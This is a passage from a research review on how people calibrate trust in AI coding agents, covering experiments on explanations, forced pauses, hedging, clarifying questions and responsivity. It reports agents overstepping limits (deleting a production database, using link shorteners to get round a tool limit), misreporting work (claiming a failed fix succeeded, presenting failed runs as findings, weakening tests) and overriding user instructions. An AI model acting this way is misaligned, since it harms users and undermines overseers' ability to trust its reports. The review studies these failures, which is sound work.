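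Each of the 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the verdict was right and learned the answer immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the animation didn't help, and the AI was right only half the time. To score above 50 percent, people had to learn how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. A perfect observer would have scored 97 percent.

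Each participant saw one of four patterns for 50 rounds:

| Pattern | When the AI was probably right | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People in all four groups got better at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and didn't just become more suspicious. Those with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62 percent of its wrong verdicts. By the end, they accepted 19 percent of the wrong ones and 92 percent of the right ones. The reversed pattern was much harder to learn, and 44 percent of that group failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other groups.

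Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how often the person expects it to be right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is their sensitivity to the stated confidence. On average, *b* started at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69, so people expected answers given with 50 percent confidence to be right about 65 percent of the time. After each round, both values shift in proportion to how surprising the result was. People with the overconfident AI lowered *b*, and people with the underconfident AI raised it. To learn the reversed pattern, people needed *w* to become negative. Those who failed ended with *w* near zero, so they had learned to ignore the stated confidence but not to invert it.

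A consistently overconfident agent is therefore fairly manageable if its users get feedback. But the experiment made learning unusually easy, because the agent's confidence number separated right verdicts from wrong ones almost perfectly and users saw the correct answer immediately. If an agent is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, users can't learn from its confidence which verdicts to trust.

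Even an informative confidence score may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that the AI was unsure did not help them find the right answer.

Designers can also mark uncertainty within the text. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people answered law-school admission test questions and estimated quantities in pictures, with advice from a language model. One group saw the advice with its less probable words highlighted in red or pink. On the test questions, this group resisted bad advice 62 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people who saw plain advice. But it also accepted good advice less often (52 percent compared with 66), though that drop could be due to chance. The highlighting seems mostly to have made people warier of all advice, and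 they rated the model as less accurate and less helpful.

### Explanations

An explanation should expose faulty reasoning, so that people reject the AI's wrong answers and keep its right ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this on three tasks, with about 100 people in each group. People judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as people, so that neither could succeed just by deferring to the other. Every group with AI help saw the AI's confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted phrase or a short argument.

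The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people shown the AI's confidence score without an explanation were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the AI and 82 percent for people working alone. With an explanation added, they were right 88 percent of the time. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer persuaded people whether the answer was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

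Another version gave arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People followed the AI less in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve, probably because they still had to find the right answer themselves. They liked the help anyway. Among people judging beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the best-written explanations called the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

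The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues had somewhat more favourable results. Highlighted words led people to accept more correct advice. After seeing the advice, people with highlighting became about 2.5 points more accurate, while those without it became about 1.6 points less accurate. The researchers suggest that the highlighting may have taught people something about the task, at which most people barely beat chance. A programmer might learn a new language this way, but it would do little to protect her from persuasive but wrong advice.

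Newer experiments have mostly found that explanations either have no effect or make people more confident or more compliant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy, while the explanation made them more confident without improving accuracy further. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation, and found no difference in people's confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI.

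Showing people the parts of an AI's judgement can also mislead them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people assessed used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw a separate verdict based on each source. People followed the AI more when the two verdicts agreed, although it was right 75 percent of the time either way. Conflicting verdicts had no effect, although the researchers had expected them to make people more cautious. A programmer might be similarly reassured when two models approve the same command, even if both are prone to the same mistake.

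*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but on harder ones, people who saw an explanation followed fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's prediction. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand and when people earned more for a correct answer.

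Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. This would explain many disappointing results elsewhere, since checking an argument about a law question takes about as much work as answering the question, whereas a route through a maze is much easier to check than to find. The programmer may need longer to verify a paragraph on why a command is safe than to verify the command itself. But if the tool looked up the name of the live database and the number of rows the command would delete, she could check both in a few seconds.

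### Forced pauses and first answers

A cognitive forcing function makes a person think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. The three forcing designs required people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

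When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing designs followed its advice 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in the comparison groups. They chose the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent. People with no AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

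Yet overall accuracy at finding the ingredient was almost the same, 57 percent with forcing and 56 percent without. People's improvement on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong would have raised the total by almost 5 points if they had done equally well on the rest. But the published averages imply that their accuracy fell by about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right. Forcing did help people tell good suggestions from bad, since it raised the rejection rate far more for bad ones. But the AI made three times as many good suggestions, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Forcing is more useful when accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one, as with a command that deletes customer records.

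People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so user ratings are a poor guide for choosing a design. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how much time the forcing designs added. A programmer who had to wait 30 seconds at each of 100 prompts would lose 50 minutes, and she might spend that time reading email rather than thinking about the prompts.

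Later results are mixed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested advice that left out its final answer, so people had to work it out from the argument or the calculation. They resisted more bad advice on the law questions, but on the estimation task they often ignored good advice too, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the AI's influence.

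On the law questions, a one-sentence reminder to verify the advice was the only one of the three changes in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that significantly improved the combined score for appropriate reliance. People who saw it accepted 71 percent of good advice and resisted 56 percent of bad advice, compared with 66 and 44 percent for those who didn't. The reminder took hardly any time, but it had no such effect on the estimation task, and each person answered only two questions of each kind. The researchers expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes, and the programmer's permission prompt is already a warning of that kind.

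### Feedback on past accuracy

People can also judge an agent by its record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which observed accuracy affected acceptance more than stated confidence did. The best evidence that feedback improves discrimination comes from Li and Steyvers. People with the reversed AI began below chance and ended well above it, which they could hardly have done without being told the right answers. But everyone in the experiment received feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much feedback adds or how much of it people need.

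Feedback can also lead people to accept or reject all of an AI's advice. Participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* learned the right answer after each question. One stopped taking the AI's advice after it made two errors, while another made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time. A single success rate encourages this, so the programmer needs separate rates for routine bugs and payment bugs.

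Splitting an agent's track record by type of task leaves less evidence for each type. If the agent has succeeded at 18 of 20 similar jobs, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 68 and 99 percent. The employer also has to wait to learn which jobs succeeded. It could mark the changes that somebody later had to reverse, but undiscovered faults would still count as successes.

### Training, rotation and unaided practice

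Training could let people see the agent fail where it can do no harm, and so correct the false impression left by a clean record. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, which resembles such training, people learned to judge an unfamiliar AI in about nine minutes by seeing it fail half the time. But the experiment did not test whether they later remembered what they had learned or could apply it to another task.

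In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), users who had experienced a given failure rated it as more noticeable than did users who had never experienced it but thought it plausible. Perhaps people learn from experience what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so the difference might exist even if they learned nothing from experience.

Interrupting people as they make a decision seems to work better than telling them about their biases. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which prompts at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than educational programmes did. An employer with a limited budget might therefore do better to improve the prompts for a few dangerous actions than to send everyone on a course.

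*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes a broader training programme in which employers teach people what errors to expect and how to notice when their own attention is flagging. Employers would also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. The paper supports these measures with older research but does not test them on people overseeing agents.

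Rotating reviewers should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so rotation alone would not solve the problem. Unaided practice addresses the slower loss of skill. A programmer who writes some payment code herself every week will plausibly better understand what the agent does to it, but nobody knows how much practice would be enough.

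The paper also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. This can reveal poor oversight quickly, because someone who catches half of such errors has only about a 3 percent chance of missing five in a row. Planted errors also make bad commands more common, which gives people a reason to keep reading. But they are a form of surveillance, and the paper warns that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. People might also learn to recognise the planted errors instead of the real ones.

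### After the agent makes a mistake

An error usually lowers trust more than a success raises it, and Li and Steyvers' model shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose the programmer expects the agent to be right 90 percent of the time. A success differs from her expectation by 0.1 and an error by 0.9, so if she learns equally readily from both, she needs about eight successes to undo one error. People who worked with the overconfident AI adjusted their baseline trust more readily after errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after successes (0.29). At those rates, the programmer would need about twelve successes. People who worked with the underconfident AI learned more readily from successes, so distrust does not always build faster than trust.

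This calculation covers baseline trust in a simple task with instant answers. After a serious failure in real work, other things matter, such as whether the programmer thinks the cause was temporary. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) discusses work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw, who argue that people do not regain trust after a failure in the same way they first built it. People who blame a failure on temporary circumstances may also be slow to stop relying on the system.

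Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk or conflicting information, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's stated trust fell modestly after the errors and their reliance fell even less. A programmer may therefore say she no longer trusts the agent but keep approving its commands, and an employer who surveyed her would think she had stopped relying on it too much.

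The evidence on repairing trust is weaker still. Fike and colleagues mention apologies, explanations and signals of transparency as ways to restore it, but none of the six studies tested whether these bring reliance back to the right level. An experiment could show that an apology raises trust without showing that it improves calibration, and if the agent still has the same fault, the added trust makes calibration worse.

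A good test would try the same trust repair with two agents, one whose developers had fixed its fault and one that still had the fault, and see whether people came to trust the fixed agent more. An apology or a promise would sound the same from both agents, so it could not help people tell them apart. An explanation might help if it described a cause that people could check. For example, a developer could tell the programmer that the agent no longer has the password it misused, and she could confirm this herself.

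### What researchers have tested with agents

The experiments on dots, reviews, meals, mazes and car prices all asked for one judgement at a time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to an agent's work. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts that followed the plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before making a final judgement, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

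People who were asked to identify assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking that kind of question. The people asked about assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than those asked a what-if question, but not significantly fewer than those asked no question. The what-if question may simply have been a bad one, although participants rated it as more helpful.

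*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface on real runs of a web-browsing agent. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent's final results were correct, using either this interface or the ordinary record of the agent's steps. Each person judged four results with each, and half of the results were wrong.

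Accuracy was 73 percent with the ordinary record and 77 percent with the new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, and that the gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct ones. People caught errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident with it when they accepted a wrong result, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

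One likely reason is that the new interface repeated the agent's mistakes. The list was based on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. In an earlier round of the study, people had often accepted wrong results because the process looked reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful improvement, but the result is a warning against relying on an agent to check its own work.

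Confidence is also a poor guide to whether somebody has checked an agent's code properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. Bobko, Hirshfield and Eloy built a testbed for human-agent teams and found that greater transparency supported calibrated trust and lowered workload. Their testbed was a controlled setting, though, and people have much more to follow during long runs on live systems.

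### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The best-supported finding is that ordinary explanations do not reliably help people reject an AI's wrong answers. Several experiments support this, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis which found that explanations added no benefit beyond that of the AI's predictions. The remedies below are ordered roughly by the strength of the evidence that they help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The order is a judgement, especially near the top.

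| Remedy | Evidence that it improves discrimination | Tests with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback on accuracy, with an informative confidence score | Large gains in all four groups of one experiment | None on long tasks |
| Explanations much easier to check than the task | Fewer wrong answers accepted in five linked maze studies | Checking was faster in one small study, but people caught no more errors |
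| Forced pauses or first answers | A real gain in one experiment, mixed results since | One study of plans, with no clear gain over asking nothing |
| Confidence scores or highlighting without feedback | Mostly a change in overall reliance | Little evidence |
| Training with failures, rotation, unaided practice | Plausible, but mostly untested | Proposals only |
| Apologies and promises after an error | No good evidence | Little evidence |

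Feedback ranks first because its effect was large and appeared even when the AI's confidence was misleading. Easily checked explanations rank second because, although more studies support them, all of those studies used the same kind of maze. An employer could reasonably reverse this order for work where the right answer isn't known for months, since feedback would arrive too late to help.

The evidence for these remedies doesn't extend to coding agents, so it makes sense to test any remedy on the people who will use it. Suppose a company's programmers catch 15 percent of planted commands, and the company hopes a new prompt will raise that to 30 percent. To have a good chance of detecting the improvement, it would need about 120 planted commands with each prompt, ideally each shown to a different person. It should also count how many harmless commands people refuse, because a prompt that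 merely frightened them would make them refuse more harmless commands as well as more planted ones.

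## How should an agent behave so that people trust it to the right degree?

Developers can train an agent to say when it is unsure, to ask instead of guessing, and to admit when it has failed. Unlike prompts, displays and training courses, this changes the agent itself. If the agent's reports are accurate, a programmer could use them to adjust her trust in it.

### Putting uncertainty into words

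The probability a language model assigns to its answer is a rough signal of whether that answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with how confident people were after reading the model's explanation. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations failed to convey much of the information in the models' own probabilities about which answers were right. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models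 were right.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people's ratings were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

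This was a simulation, because nobody in the experiment saw only matched wording. Matched wording also did not make people's own answers more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. A programmer whose agent says it is unsure is in a better position, because she can test its work before accepting it.

Models seldom hedge unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions. About 75 percent of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, so a hedge was a useful warning, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40 percent of the time.

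The same word can also mean different things to a person and a model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions and compared them with how often models were right when they used them. When models said "possible", they were often much surer of the answer than a person using the word would be. The researchers wrote an algorithm that uses a model's right and wrong answers to learn what probability each of its expressions stands for, but it has to do this separately for each model.

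Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model's wording should match its internal uncertainty about each answer. "I am confident" would mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. If a model hedged every answer equally, its hedging could match its average error rate but wouldn't show the user which answers to check. They think this approach is feasible because the wording only has to reflect the model's internal state, not the truth. The model would still make what they call honest mistakes, where it is confident but wrong.

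*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model's wording can be made to match its internal confidence. Across seven models, training for step-by-step reasoning did not by itself improve the match, and prompts designed to improve it did not carry over to reasoning models. Different ways of measuring internal confidence also gave different results for the same text, so there may be no single internal confidence for the wording to match.

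### Hedges in the right places

Even a clear hedge helps only if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, 210 people read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI picked a piece and placed it. The readers then decided whether to accept the move. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36 percent of the time.

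| What people saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The hedges in the third row worked almost as well as seeing the board, but researchers who knew the answers had placed them. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty often fell on correct moves. People responded to these hedges as they should have, so acceptance of those moves dropped from 87 to 49 percent.

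The precise description is a more practical improvement because the AI only has to say which piece it placed and doesn't need to know how reliable it is. Similarly, a programmer can spot the mistake herself if the agent reports "I deleted 41,000 rows from the orders table in the live database", but not if it reports "I cleaned up the old orders". However, the participants were judging recordings and might have behaved differently if they had been finishing a puzzle themselves.

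### Asking before guessing

An agent that is unsure what its user means can also ask. In the puzzle task, three OpenAI models asked on only 3.5 to 16.7 percent of instructions when they saw the pieces as images. When the researchers added look-alike pieces, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. They tended to choose the wrong look-alike with nearly as much confidence as the right piece. An agent could similarly confuse a test database with a live one that has a similar name.

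Sadi and colleagues found a similar reluctance when they removed the key detail from questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the complete questions. Only 6 percent of the answers mentioned an assumption or the missing detail.

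An agent that guesses can do more damage than a chatbot. In 2026, an agent working on a task in a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew on incidents like this to build 69 kinds of task in software operations. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action and the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without permission prompts.

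When the instruction named the target exactly, the agents did what the user wanted and nothing more in 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. That fell to 9 percent when the target was vaguest. The agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but they were almost as likely to act on shared or live systems (64.0 percent of runs), where a mistake could do more damage, as on contained ones (65.5 percent). Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest agents may do better.

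How readily an agent asks questions should depend heavily on how much damage a wrong guess could do. Suppose a question takes the programmer 2 minutes to answer. If a wrong guess would take 10 minutes to undo, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 20 percent. If the repair would take two working days, that threshold drops to about 0.2 percent. This calculation leaves out the attention each question uses up, which is another reason to save questions for the actions that could do the most harm.

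Agents are worst at asking about limits. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. It compared complete instructions with versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Agents asked for clarification in about 9 to 11 percent of the incomplete versions in three of the harnesses, and in 27 percent in the fourth.

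When the goal was unclear, agents often failed to finish. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as with complete instructions, but broke the intended rules much more often. Compliance fell from 99 percent with complete instructions to 47 percent with ambiguous constraints and 5 percent with missing ones. The last figure is a harsh measure because nobody had told the agents the rules they were judged against. But it also shows why agents don't ask about missing constraints, since they can finish a task without knowing the rules but not without knowing what to produce.

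Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents asked would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only 3 when the constraints were unclear. A programmer therefore can't count on the agent to ask about a constraint she forgot to mention. She has to write down the constraints that matter before the agent starts, as anticipatory oversight requires.

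The two studies differ on what makes an agent ask. Ji and colleagues attribute it mainly to the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses they tried. Huang and colleagues found more variation between harnesses than between models, though mostly because of a single harness. Both clearly matter, so an employer would have to test the combination of model and harness it plans to use. For example, one small OpenAI model asked in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness and in 11 percent in another.

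### Reporting unfinished and failed work

The programmer also depends on what the agent tells her when it stops. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a key finding. These cases show that agents sometimes make false reports, but not how often.

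Honest reports of failure make reports of success more informative. Suppose an agent completes 80 jobs out of 100 but reports all 100 as done. A programmer who knows its average success rate learns nothing more from these reports. If the agent admits 10 of its 20 failures, 80 of the 90 jobs it reports as done are done, or 89 percent. If it admits 18, the figure is 98 percent, and she can spend most of her checking time on the jobs it has flagged. The agent is no more capable than before, but she can judge much better which of its jobs to trust.

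Training agents to be honest may solve only part of the problem. Yona and colleagues cite research by Joglekar and colleagues in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to factual errors. An agent might therefore learn to admit that it weakened a test to make it pass, but it can't admit that its fix failed if it wrongly believes the fix works. Its report is more useful if it lists which tests ran, which it skipped or changed, and what remains undone, so that the user can check the result without relying on the agent's opinion.

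### Sounding like a person

First-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but…", can lower trust in an AI. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. Such phrases made its users less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it. A human-like manner can also raise trust. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that it can give people a sense of understanding an AI, but that its effects vary widely and are sometimes inappropriate. In Holbrook's simulated drone mission, a human-like body made almost no difference to trust.

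An agent's manner can also change for reasons unrelated to its reliability. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested gave answers about 45 percent longer when users identified themselves as patients, physicians or researchers. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, so a user might trust an answer more just because she had introduced herself. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and the explanations in that experiment differed in length by much more than 45 percent. Still, the possibility is a reason to keep an agent's reports short and specific, whatever personality its developer gives it.

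### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave: Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The table compares the January 2026 constitution with the December 2025 Model Spec. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
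|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has | The model should express uncertainty when it ought to affect what the user does |
| Dependence | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | The model should support the user's ties to other people and not encourage emotional reliance |
| Scope | Claude should stay within what its users have asked for and authorised, and take special care before destructive actions | The model should act within an agreed scope, which covers side effects and when to pause |
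| Correction | Claude may object, but should not undermine legitimate human oversight | The model should not pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown |

The two documents largely agree on honesty, but the Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Yona and colleagues view hedged wrong answers more favourably, as hypotheses for the user to consider. For an agent, the better policy depends on whether the user can consider the hypothesis before the agent acts on it.

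The constitution's test for dependence fits the programmer's situation better, since her problem isn't emotional. She would probably endorse letting the agent write code she could have written herself, but she might not endorse losing the ability to judge that code. That loss could happen so gradually that nothing prompts her to reflect on it.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but models don't always comply. For example, the Claude models that used link shorteners to get around a limit in their tools exceeded their authorised scope. Neither document states how often a model asks before a destructive action or reports a failure truthfully. Users need those rates for the model and harness they use to calibrate their trust.

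### Supporting a process of trusting

In an article published online in 2021 and in print in 2023, Erin Chiou and John Lee, the Lee of Lee and See, argue that designers of increasingly capable machines should support a process of trusting rather than try to maximise or calibrate trust. In this process, a person and a machine influence each other over repeated interactions, and trust develops from how each responds to the other.

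Calibration usually means adjusting a person's trust to fit the machine, but the programmer can also change the agent to fit her trust. If she distrusts its database work, she can tell it to propose database changes but never make them. If it complies, it deserves the level of trust she already had. The National Academies call this directability, the ability to influence another's behaviour and be influenced in turn, and recommend studying it alongside transparency.

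Chiou and John Lee, whom the National Academies quote at length, also give reasons why calibrated trust may not improve results. Calibration, like confidence displays, helps little when the person and the machine struggle with the same cases. A person may also be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than she would, because this frees her for something more important. For example, a programmer might let the agent write mediocre documentation while she reviews the payment code.

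These cases show that calibration isn't enough, but they don't show that it is the wrong aim. The programmer who delegates the documentation can know exactly how mediocre it will be. If she thought it was excellent, she might send it to customers without reading it.

Conflicting goals are a stronger reason to look beyond calibration. The National Academies point out that people may distrust a well-performing AI because it acts on information they don't have. Suppose the agent refuses to release a fix because it has read a colleague's notice that nobody should change the live system today. The programmer hasn't seen the notice, so the refusal looks to her like a malfunction. A sentence about the notice would help her, as would a way to tell the agent that the colleague has made an exception, but statistics on the agent's accuracy wouldn't.

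### Five criteria of responsivity

Erin Chiou and John Lee argue that this process is supported by "responsivity", which they define as how effectively a machine adapts to the person and the situation. Chiou and Jessica Lee propose five criteria for measuring it in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. The examples below apply these criteria to the coding agent.

- **Ability.** The machine has the information, time and tools it needs, and says so promptly if it doesn't. An agent that cannot read the payment logs tells the programmer at the start, instead of guessing from the code why customers are paying twice.
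- **Human-centredness.** It anticipates what the person needs and notices when she has missed something. After forty harmless commands, the agent points out that the next one touches the live database.
- **Collaboration.** Both sides know who is doing what, and the machine takes the initiative only where that is appropriate. The agent fixes the billing code but leaves refunds to the programmer, who has told it that she prefers to write those herself.
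- **Contextualisation.** It monitors its surroundings and interprets changes in them. The agent notices that a colleague has edited the same file since it started, and checks whether its fix still makes sense.
- **Prioritisation.** It puts shared goals ahead of one person's local goals when they conflict. The programmer wants to skip the last tests and go to lunch, but the agent reminds her that the shop needs to charge each customer only once.

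Prioritisation is the most contentious criterion. An agent that ran the tests despite her instructions, in order to put shared goals first, would be replacing her reading of those goals with its own, which might be wrong. Chiou and Jessica Lee suggest that a machine could state how uncertain it is about its alignment with the shared goals. It would be safer still for the agent to object and then let her decide, unless her employer requires the tests.

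The project team calls the five criteria preliminary. Its experts listed 15 issues known to arise when people work with machines and grouped them into the five criteria. A literature search then returned 2,981 titles, and the team prioritised 315 for full review. The team reports substantial support for each criterion, but this support is weaker than it sounds because the searches combined terms such as "adaptability" with "trust", which favoured studies that linked the two.

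The planned next step was to turn the criteria into a scoring guide and test it on people. Such a study would need to show that different raters give the same agent similar scores, and that the scores predict something important, such as whether users catch the agent's mistakes. Without that evidence, designers can reasonably use the criteria as a checklist, but not to measure agents.

### Do tracking and tracing leave a gap?

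Chiou and Jessica Lee regard tracking and tracing as important but high-level standards. These standards can show whether a system is under meaningful control overall, but give little guidance on how a person and a machine should interact at a given moment. They also argue that complete control is impossible in open environments, so control depends partly on how people and the machine respond to each other.

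Suppose at noon the programmer learns that the accountants need some records she told the agent to delete. Tracking requires that the agent's behaviour would change in response to this reason. Responsivity addresses what tracking doesn't specify: how the news should reach the agent, whether the agent should have checked before deleting, and whether a question at that moment would interrupt something more urgent.

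Responsivity therefore looks more like a means of achieving tracking than a third condition of control. Tracking already applies to the person and the machine together, so an agent that ignores her message at noon fails it. Responsivity also does little for tracing, which depends on people, not on how attentive the agent is.

### Trust that a responsive agent hasn't earned

Responsivity might also produce overtrust. An agent could remember the programmer's preferences, time its questions well and explain itself politely, yet be bad at payment code. People already trust models that flatter them, and a model trained to adapt to its user could learn to please her instead of helping her. The ability criterion guards against this by requiring the agent to disclose its limits, which it can do only if it recognises them.

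An experiment could test this by giving people two agents with the same manner, one of which made more mistakes. If people relied equally on both, responsivity would have raised trust without making it more accurate. Researchers could also compare two equally accurate agents, only one of which asked questions and admitted failures, to see whether its users caught more mistakes than the other agent's users did.

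### Is an agent a teammate?

People who take the relational view often call AI agents teammates. The word is harmless insofar as it means that a person and an agent depend on each other's work. But it also suggests a colleague who shares the team's goals, and the National Academies warn against taking shared goals for granted. A programmer who thinks of her agent as a colleague may expect it to ask before doing anything drastic to a live system, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested did not become noticeably more cautious on live systems.

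Some ways people earn each other's trust may not work for machines. The National Academies describe strain tests, in which a teammate gives up time or some other benefit to help, and others trust them more as a result. An agent that drops its task to help a programmer gives up nothing comparable, so its helpfulness is much weaker evidence of how it will behave when goals conflict. An agent also cannot share the blame with its teammates.

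Defenders of teaming can reply that a fixed division of labour stops working when the work changes from hour to hour. Chiou and Jessica Lee make this point about the older practice of giving people and machines the tasks each does best. The programmer does need an agent that can adapt to such changes. But a developer can build one without calling it a teammate, and the plainer word "agent" would probably mislead the programmer less.

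### Does trust get in the way?

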